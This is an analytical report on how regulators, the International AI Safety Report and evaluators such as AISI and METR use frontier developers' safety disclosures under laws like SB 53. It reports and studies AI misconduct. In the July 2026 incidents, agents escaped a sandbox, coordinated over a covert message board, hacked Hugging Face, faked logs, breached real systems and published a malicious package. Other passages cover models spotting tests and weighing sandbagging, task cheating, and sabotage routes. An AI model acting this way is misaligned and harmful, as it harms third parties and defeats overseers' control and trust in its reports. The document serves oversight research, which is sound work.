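# How governments, evaluators and researchers have used the safety disclosures of frontier AI developers

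## What developers disclose and what counts as using it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish a good deal about the dangers of their models, including what a new model can do, how they tested it, what safeguards they added and, sometimes, what went wrong. These disclosures were voluntary for several years, but since January 2026 California has required some of them under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Other governments have adopted their own rules.

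The case for such laws depends largely on how other people use the documents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, while delay may leave the public exposed. SB 53 aims to ease the dilemma by making developers produce evidence for later policy. That only works if someone uses the evidence, for example to assess risks, draft a bill or decide whether to open an inquiry.

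### The four kinds of document

Developers usually publish a system card (some call it a "model card") on the day they release a new model. Their staff write it, sometimes with results from outside testers, and it covers the model's capabilities, test results, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, for instance, includes two benchmarks of how well a model finds new vulnerabilities in software. Outsiders often cannot check such figures. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both run hacking tests with some safeguards switched off to measure what the underlying model can do, and the public never gets that version.

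A safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Because the developer writes the framework before it knows how a particular model will perform, outsiders can later compare what the developer promised with what it did, and can see when it changes those promises.

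In a risk report, the developer argues for a conclusion as well as listing results. For example, it may argue that a specified harm is unlikely because the model lacks a necessary skill or because monitoring would catch it. Anthropic published a pilot risk report in 2025 on sabotage by its own models. A risk report need not accompany a release, and it can cover models that only the company's own staff use. It is useful to readers because others can challenge its reasoning step by step.

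Finally, a developer publishes an incident report after its models do something they should not have. The report normally contains a timeline, an account of the causes, a list of who was affected and a plan to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, for instance, includes a log of key technical events, a section on whether the safeguards on its public products would have caught the behaviour, and a plan covering infrastructure security, monitoring, model training and incident response.

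### The incidents of July 2026

That technical report concerned an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried it out during an internal test of hacking skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account on 26 August. The models were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an AI agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had meant to keep them off the internet. They got out by exploiting Artifactory, an internal service for installing software packages, which they also used as a message board to share discoveries. They then broke into Hugging Face in search of answers to the test, running code on dozens of its servers and obtaining credentials and a limited amount of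 private data. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The models had not needed to escape their test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after recognising that the target was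 real. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Incident reports also change after publication, so anyone relying on one needs to know which version they have. OpenAI's notice of 21 July referred to a "pre-release model". A week later the company added that this was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. The July notice credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity. In the August account, the company acknowledged that an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, and that the leaders who handled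 a security incident on 5 July had not understood what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with that admission. A regulator who wrote to OpenAI in late July would have had much less information than one who wrote in September.

### Which disclosures the law requires

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every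 year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification.

The law also requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. Smaller companies can provide just basic information, such as the release date, intended uses and a way to contact them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. Developers can include all of this in their system cards, so the law in effect turned part of an existing voluntary document into a legal filing.

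California State Assembly staff noted in their analysis of the bill that it requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but prescribes no particular standard for the explanation. But the bill does prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer also violates the statute if it breaks its own framework. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

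Some of what developers must report is not made public. Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. These confidential summaries are the closest thing in the law to a compulsory risk report. All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

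The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of incident in the statute involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's accounts describe stolen credentials and data, not injuries. The other kind covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack comes closer to this one, because the evaluation group METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and ExploitGym is designed to test hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Someone could argue that the attack qualified,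 but they would still have to show the increase in catastrophic risk.

The most detailed incident reports of 2026 reached the public because the companies chose to publish them. OpenAI also chose which outsiders got access and on what terms. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they covered as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives it as 26 June to 13 July. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for this sort of conduct.

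New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires frameworks and transparency reports, but it shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois' SB 315 has the same deadline and maximum penalty. Its registration requirement starts in January 2027, and from 2028 large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have substantially complied, and publish the audit report with redactions. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, so the Illinois reports may give outsiders their first regular check on whether a developer's account of its own compliance is true.

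The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and extra duties on those whose models pose what it calls systemic risk. Providers in this second group must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model the chapter covers. Much of this material is not public.

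### Four degrees of use

A claim that a regulator "used" a system card can mean several things. The weakest is citation, where the regulator mentions the card. Reliance is stronger and means that a finding would lose support without something in the document. A document can also be a trigger, which prompts someone to open an inquiry or demand answers. Use is decisive when the decision would have been different without the document.

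In an invented example, a developer called Halden releases a model with a system card. A table in the card shows that people without laboratory training completed seven of the ten steps in a procedure for making a toxin when they had the model's help, and three when they had only a search engine. A senator cites the card in a speech about biological weapons, though she could have made the same speech with a newspaper article. A scientific panel relies on the card when it concludes that current models give novices practical help with toxins, because the table is its only evidence. The card is a trigger for staff in an attorney general's office, who notice that Halden ran the test before it had finished its safeguards and write to ask for later results. The card is decisive when a safety agency orders Halden to withdraw the model, because the agency has no other evidence and would not have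 acted without the table.

If the agency had also run its own trial and got the same result, the card would not have been decisive, because the agency would have issued the order anyway. It might still have quoted Halden's table and relied on it in its reasoning, and the text of the order could have been identical. Counting references in official documents therefore reveals little about what influenced the officials who wrote them.

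A higher degree of use does not necessarily include the lower ones. The attorney general's staff in the example wrote because they doubted that the table described the finished product, so they were not relying on it. An omission can also prompt this kind of use, as when someone writes to ask why a developer left out a test that its own framework promised.

### Testing for decisive use

A document was decisive if the decision-maker would have made a different decision without it. The evidence for this has to come from the reasons the decision-maker gave, the other evidence it had at the time, and the relevant dates. If these don't settle the matter, decisive use is unproven, though it may still have occurred.

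To judge whether a response depended on a disclosure, one should imagine that the event still happened but the document was never published. The two disclosures of July 2026 give different results under this test. Without OpenAI's notice, the public would still have known that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had already announced it. The notice added whose models were responsible and details of how they got out. An official could have opened a general inquiry into AI-driven hacking based on Hugging Face's announcement alone, but an inquiry into OpenAI in particular would probably have depended on the notice, unless Hugging Face or somebody else would soon have traced the attack. In the Anthropic case, the two organisations that the company had reached had not detected the intrusions. If Anthropic had kept quiet, there might have been no public event for a regulator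 to respond to, so there would be a much stronger case that an inquiry into those breaches depended on the disclosure.

Sometimes several documents contain the same facts. By the end of August, an official could have learned about the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's July notice, its August summary, its technical report or the analysis by METR and Redwood. Removing any one of these might change nothing, and applying the test to each document separately would then lead to the conclusion that none of them mattered. It makes more sense to remove everything that came from the developer, including outside analyses that depended on access it granted, and then apply the test.

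A document may also affect only part of a decision. Suppose a regulator would have opened an inquiry anyway, but opened it a month earlier or added a question about monitoring because of an incident report. The report was then decisive for the timing or scope of the inquiry, but not for the choice to investigate.

Anthropic's review is a well-documented case of a developer using another's disclosure. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted the review, which began on 23 July, and gives no other reason for starting it then. The disclosure was clearly a trigger and very likely a decisive one, although the party that acted on it was a competitor rather than a government.

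### Why public records mislead

Officials use developers' disclosures in ways the public cannot see. Someone who receives a classified briefing about a model cannot quote it, and any decision that follows will be publicly explained in some other way or not at all. Confidential filings create the same problem on a larger scale. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the public-records law does not apply to incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, or reports from employees who raise concerns. The legislature said that releasing such material could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may still share incident reports and employee reports with legislators, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies, so a legislator could change her vote because of a report that journalists and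 researchers cannot obtain.

From 2027, California will publish two anonymised annual summaries of these reports. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) lists one on critical safety incidents, from the Office of Emergency Services, and one on what employees have reported, from the Attorney General. Johnson (2025) pointed out for the news site CalMatters that the public will not learn from the incident summary which models were involved. It will therefore be hard to match an entry to a later decision about a particular company.

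People also use these documents indirectly. If a legislator reads in Axios that OpenAI missed warning signs and then demands an explanation, she is acting on the contents of OpenAI's technical report, even if she has never opened it. Her letter may cite the article or no source.

Counting citations, by contrast, overstates use, because citing a document takes little effort. A speechwriter can add a system card to a finished text, and an agency can quote one to support an order it had already settled on for other reasons. Repeated coverage inflates the count further. On 26 August Fortune and Axios each ran a story about the same OpenAI report, and a simple count of mentions would treat that as two uses of the company's evidence before any official had done anything with it. Better evidence comes from records that show what information a decision-maker had and when, such as an order with written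 reasons, a hearing transcript or a court filing with the document attached.

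## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. It numbers its references, so readers can trace a sentence in the summary to the system card or safety framework that supports it and see where the report relies on developers' disclosures.

### Who commissions and writes the report

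World leaders mandated the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. According to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, the UK government commissioned the report, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, hosts its secretariat. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

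A team of more than 30 writers, many of them from universities and research institutes, has full discretion over the content of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project and has ultimate responsibility for the text. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN have nominees on an advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. The countries include China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

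The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, and it includes a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. It therefore presents the views of a group of scientists and does not commit those governments to act.

Outside reviewers of the draft included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which wrote many of the documents that the report cites. A company can correct a misquotation of its own test results, but its review does not independently confirm that those results were right.

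The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it includes neither the transparency reports that SB 53 has required since January 2026 nor OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the July 2026 incidents.

### How much of it rests on developers' documents

The British think tank BISI puts the number of references in the report at 1,451 in its summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An asterisk marks each "industry-affiliated" reference, meaning that an AI company published it or that more than half of its authors work for one. A paper by three company researchers and three academics gets no asterisk, so an unmarked source may still have substantial company involvement.

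Of the first 154 references, 58 have an asterisk and eight are system cards or model cards. Anthropic wrote two of the eight, OpenAI three, Google two and the French developer Mistral one. None of the 154 is a safety framework. These figures are not a reliable guide to the whole list, because references are numbered in order of appearance and the first few dozen come mainly from a table of example AI systems. All eight cards appear in that table, where they do little more than identify a product, a use that counts as citation in the terms set out earlier.

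The report relies much more heavily on developers' disclosures in two other sections. In the section on biological and chemical risks, in the chapter on risks, Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 eight times, and their chart of model performance on weapons-related benchmarks uses results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The section on risk management practices, in the final chapter, describes 12 safety frameworks in detail. By comparison, much of the evidence on jobs comes from surveys and employment data that do not depend on developers' disclosures.

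The dependence on companies in biology is partly due to legal and security restrictions on other evidence. To measure how much a model helps someone make a weapon, researchers run an "uplift study", which compares people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as the internet. Bengio and colleagues explain that running or even publishing such a study could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often test harmless substitute tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Other relevant data is classified. Developers run their own tests before release and publish at least some of the results, so their system cards fill part of the gap. But companies vary in how much detail they give, and they withhold some results entirely because they are sensitive.

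### The claim about biological weapons

The 2026 edition lists among its key developments that multiple companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards, because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The body of the report includes chemical weapons in the claim and cites five references for it, all of them developers' own documents. They cover Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

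Bengio and colleagues also describe what each company did. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" capability, a level in its Preparedness Framework for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". The company called this a precaution, since it lacked "definitive evidence". Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its tests had not definitively shown that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but the company could not rule out that further testing would. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning alert for chemical and biological risk, and the company added safeguards in response. The one-sentence version in the summary leaves out that the companies applied different thresholds.

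The claim has two parts: that the companies added safeguards, and that they did so for this reason. The companies are the only source for the reason, but outsiders can test the safeguards. Researchers have got past some filters by claiming to do legitimate research or by asking about lesser-known chemical weapons.

The second part is about the models themselves, and some of the evidence for it comes from outside the developers. One study, which has no asterisk, found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. This shows that the model has relevant knowledge, but not that a novice could use it to produce a weapon, because a novice would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Some experts think these barriers remain significant.

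The more direct evidence comes from a developer. Bengio and colleagues write that in "a recently published real-world uplift study", AI systems without the relevant safeguards gave substantially more help than internet access alone with tasks standing in for the steps of acquiring a bioweapon. They don't name the company in that sentence and cite only Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so a reader who didn't look it up could easily take the trial for academic work. Earlier uplift studies found small effects or none, though their samples were small and the models they tested soon went out of date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, had jointly funded another study but had not reported results when the edition went to press.

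In its overall conclusion, the International AI Safety Report keeps the companies' wording, "could not rule out", and does not conclude that the models are dangerous. It adds that larger studies are needed to confirm the evidence of uplift, and that it is unclear whether current evaluations overstate or understate the risk.

The report clearly relies on material from the developers here. All five references for its claim about safeguards came from them. Without the developers' material, only the virology result and a disagreement among experts about how much the practical barriers matter would remain.

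### The 12 safety frameworks

A second headline claim in the 2026 edition is that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and the report lists a framework for each. Self-reporting is not much of a weakness here, because anyone can confirm that a published framework exists.

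The date is harder to confirm. Three months earlier, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) had reported that at least 12 companies had frameworks, that the number had more than doubled in 2025, and that over half of the 12 had announced theirs that year. It cited a source without an asterisk for the last point. If the number more than doubled to 12, no more than five companies had a framework before 2025. The wording in the 2026 edition is also right only if all of those early adopters updated their frameworks during 2025. That is possible, and the report gives version numbers for some of them, such as 2.2 for Anthropic's and 3.0 for Google's. It gives neither a version number nor a date for others, such as Magic and Naver. The November wording is therefore safer to quote.

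The *Second Key Update* is one of two shorter papers that the team published between editions. The first covered new capabilities and risks, and the second covers technical safeguards and how companies and governments manage risk. It mainly describes the frameworks, whereas the section on biological weapons uses system cards as evidence about what models can do. The writers can describe a company's promises from the text alone, but to conclude that a model might help someone make a weapon, they also have to trust that the company ran its tests properly and reported them accurately.

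Companies promise quite different things in their safety frameworks. Most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on hacking and on models that act autonomously. They commonly include tests, thresholds, security measures and a list of possible responses. In the versions that the 2026 edition describes, OpenAI halts further development of a model at its "Critical" level until safeguards meet a set standard. Meta does not release a model that it rates "High", and stops development at "Critical". Nvidia scores models from one to five, and a model with the top score needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee. xAI sets its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks.

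The frameworks cannot show whether companies keep these promises. In the update, Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures to show where content came from, such as watermarking, and worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. The update also notes that many frameworks do not explicitly link a capability to its possible real-world effects, so the level of risk that a company will accept is often implicit in how it responds. In February, the writers added that external assessments of compliance remained limited. Most frameworks were recent, little information was public and no standardised external audits existed. Academic and civil-society groups had graded some of the frameworks, but grading a document does not show whether a company follows it.

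The update also draws on developers for test results. One of its highlights is that sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, can still get past safeguards about half of the time. The underlying chart compares how models from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, withstand "prompt injection", in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. The data comes from an industry-affiliated paper, and the update takes it from a 2025 Anthropic document. The body of the update describes the success rates as reported by AI developers, but the highlights, which more people will read, use only the phrase "tests show".

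### The claim about models that recognise tests

The third claim in the 2026 edition is that models can now tell more often whether they are in a test or in real use, which affects how far anyone should trust the test results in a system card. The edition calls this "situational awareness" and defines it by a model's outputs, without assuming anything about consciousness. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a developer could miss a dangerous capability and release the model.

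The International AI Safety Report cites five references for the claim. Two are system cards, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and the other three have no asterisk. The report says that the evidence comes from both third-party evaluators and developers' own tests. This claim is better supported than the one about biological weapons. It would still have support without the two system cards, but with less evidence from the newest models of the time.

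The report also gives examples from one of the unmarked studies, which tested OpenAI's o3. In one test, o3 had to answer questions about dangerous capabilities after a warning that a high score might have consequences, such as training to remove the capability. In its chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model generates before its answer, o3 raised the possibility that the task was a test of alignment and considered whether to do badly on purpose in order to be deployed. The other test used unrealistic tasks to see whether the model would falsely mark them as complete. Here the chain of thought included a remark that the tasks made no sense and might be a test.

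These examples show that a model can generate text about being in a test, but not how often this happens or how much it changes the model's behaviour. Other experiments come closer to addressing how much behaviour changes. In some, models scored lower on capability tests when told that higher scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. The writers caution that behaviour in experiments like these may not carry over to real use.

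The International AI Safety Report hedges less consistently about whether models can recognize tests than it does about biological weapons. According to the title of the figure with the o3 examples, models can "sometimes" identify a test. In the main text, leading models are "starting to reliably demonstrate" instances of situational awareness, and in the section's opening summary, models "now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests". An official could therefore quote the report in support of either a mild or a strong claim.

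The International AI Safety Report states that research into the causes of situational awareness, and into whether anyone can prevent it, is still at an early stage. Its only source for this is Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic may well be right, but a system card is an odd source for a claim about the whole field.

### From the report to governments

The report's reference list can show that experts relied on a developer's document. Evidence that an official acted on what the experts wrote would have to come from a later record, because the experts finished their work before any official read it. Such a record could be a government paper or a law that cites the report for a point that first appeared in a system card.

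Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has a web page about the report, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), which it last updated in June 2026. The page covers malicious use of AI, malfunctions and broader risks to society, such as those to the labour market. It does not mention the safeguards against biological weapons, the 12 frameworks or models that recognise tests. The department adds that uncertainty about the future highlights a need for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management practices. That is close to a recommendation, which the report itself avoids making. The page cites the report only as a whole, and nothing on it can be traced to a particular system card.

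In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, lists model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments as practical approaches to reducing serious failures. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified step if a model reaches a specified level of capability. These promises are a key part of the developers' frameworks. Vaishnaw is therefore repeating ideas that the frameworks helped to make prominent, but he names no developer and does not commit India to anything. Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, wrote in his own foreword that the India AI Impact Summit would showcase the report, but that is not evidence that the summit's participants relied on any particular claim in it.

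In the documented citations between the report and legislation, the report cites the laws. The 2026 edition cites SB 53 and the EU AI Act as examples of new transparency requirements, and says it is too early to assess in detail how they will affect risk. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, so the 2026 edition cannot have influenced it, and the state had its own expert working group to draw on. The series shares some vocabulary with the wider policy debate. The "evidence dilemma" in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* is also a central idea of the 2026 edition, and Scott Singer worked on both. This overlap shows a link between researchers, but it doesn't show that a government used a system card.

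In the section on risk management, Bengio and colleagues write that "highly consequential decisions by companies and governments about model releases" rely partly on benchmarks and evaluations. But none of the three references for this sentence is a record of a government's decision about a model. Two are industry-affiliated publications, and the third is to the voluntary commitments that 16 developers signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

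## Safety institutes and independent evaluators

The International AI Safety Report relied on published evidence, so on some questions it had little except the developers' own statements. Safety institutes and independent evaluators can test a model themselves if the developer gives them access. Some have also reviewed a developer's document claim by claim, or examined the internal records behind an incident. Their work shows how much outsiders depend on published documents and on other evidence.

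### AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed this decision to a "large increase in capabilities" and said that a limited set of partners would use the model for defensive cybersecurity. AISI tested the model before deployment and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

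Some of the tests were capture-the-flag tasks, like those in ExploitGym. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These tasks test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack involves many steps in sequence. AISI therefore also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish.

One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish a range called "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary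 IT parts of that range, so the result is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI's results back up Anthropic's claim that Mythos is exceptionally effective at finding security vulnerabilities. That is a fair reading overall, but AISI used its own tasks and did not repeat Anthropic's tests, so it did not check any particular figure in the system card.

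AISI also noted that its ranges had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools, and did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos

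AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap at least as large as that between three and six successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, and this strengthens the case for a real improvement.

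AISI noted that large jumps in capability do not always require a new model release. This is a problem for anyone who relies on system cards, because developers usually publish them on launch day and the results may no longer describe the model a few weeks later. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but it isn't obvious that every improved checkpoint would count.

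AISI can also test models from different developers on the same tasks under the same conditions. On a narrower set of tasks, it estimates how long a task can be, in expert working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, whereas in November it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, although AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the set is now too easy to show the model's upper limit.

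Such a trend would be difficult to build from system cards, because developers choose their own tests and may change them between models. For an outside comparison, AISI used estimates from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI performance on software tasks. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI says it tracks these trends to inform how governments prepare for advanced AI, so officials get evidence about developers' models without relying on the developers' documents.

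### CAISI and the GPT-5.5 system card

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card for the model has separate sections on cyber tests by CAISI, AISI and the testing firm Irregular. Another section covers Apollo Research's tests for "sandbagging", where a model deliberately does worse than it could.

In this case, OpenAI's card reports CAISI's findings, so CAISI cannot have got them from the card. OpenAI may have shared its own results with CAISI privately, but that would not be a use of a published disclosure.

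Citations are harder to interpret when a developer's system card includes a government institute's findings. An official who quotes the CAISI section of OpenAI's card is citing a company document but using a government body's findings, as summarized by OpenAI. When an institute publishes its own account, as AISI has done for its cyber ranges, readers can compare it with the developer's summary.

### When a developer publishes little or refuses access

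A safety institute can test a model without a system card. It can use a released product as any customer would, or run the model on its own computers if the developer has made the weights public. It can then compare the model with others on the same tasks and publish the results.

Tests of the public version, with its safeguards switched on, may understate what the underlying model can do. An institute needs the developer's agreement to test a model that the developer keeps to itself or shares only with selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. An institute also cannot learn from the outside how a company monitors its models internally.

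Developers can also withdraw cooperation. In September, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had refused to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its launch. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that this worried people in the British government and at AISI. An institute in this position can still read the system card when it is published, but has to take the developer's results on trust until it can run its own tests.

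Safety institutes have started to publish on the kind of conduct that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people then install. Anthropic had disclosed similar conduct by Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public registry, but the similarity does not prove that the disclosure prompted AISI's test. AISI has also published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by agents during one of its own cyber tests, and on 1 October it described security changes to its testing environment.

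### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has used developers' documents much more directly, by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models taking harmful actions on their own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR saw drafts with and without redactions, and agreed with the assessment.

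Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It covers eight ways a model could sabotage its developer or others, such as hiding flaws in code, poisoning the training data of later models and influencing decisions inside governments. METR (2026) published two reviews in March, one of the draft it received on 11 February and one of the version Anthropic revised in response. METR recommends that readers use the review of the February draft.

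According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the full text of the report, including five passages cut from the public version, and a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR accepted the reasons for the five cuts, though it asked for a more precise label on one, and said that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions.

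Anthropic's answers to METR's questions had a clearer effect. They led METR to drop three minor objections and downgrade another from significant to minor. They also revealed a problem with a result in the system card, which had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological issues and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

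METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It agreed that five of the eight routes added little risk and mostly agreed about the other three. It was uncertain about one of the report's general claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's assessment.

The first of two major disagreements concerned Anthropic's tests for such goals, which relied on artificial scenarios. METR thought Anthropic had not studied closely enough whether Opus 4.6 recognised these scenarios as tests and behaved differently as a result. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although its infrastructure and checking procedures differed between the two models.

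The second disagreement was about the evidence that Opus 4.6 lacked the skills for serious sabotage. That evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. According to the risk report, none of them believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. METR challenged this account using the system card, in which Anthropic had published more detail about the survey. Three employees had first said that such a replacement was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up. METR thought that the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

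METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This evidence came from neither the report nor the private materials. It would not be available for an unreleased model, so METR might have less evidence in a pre-deployment review.

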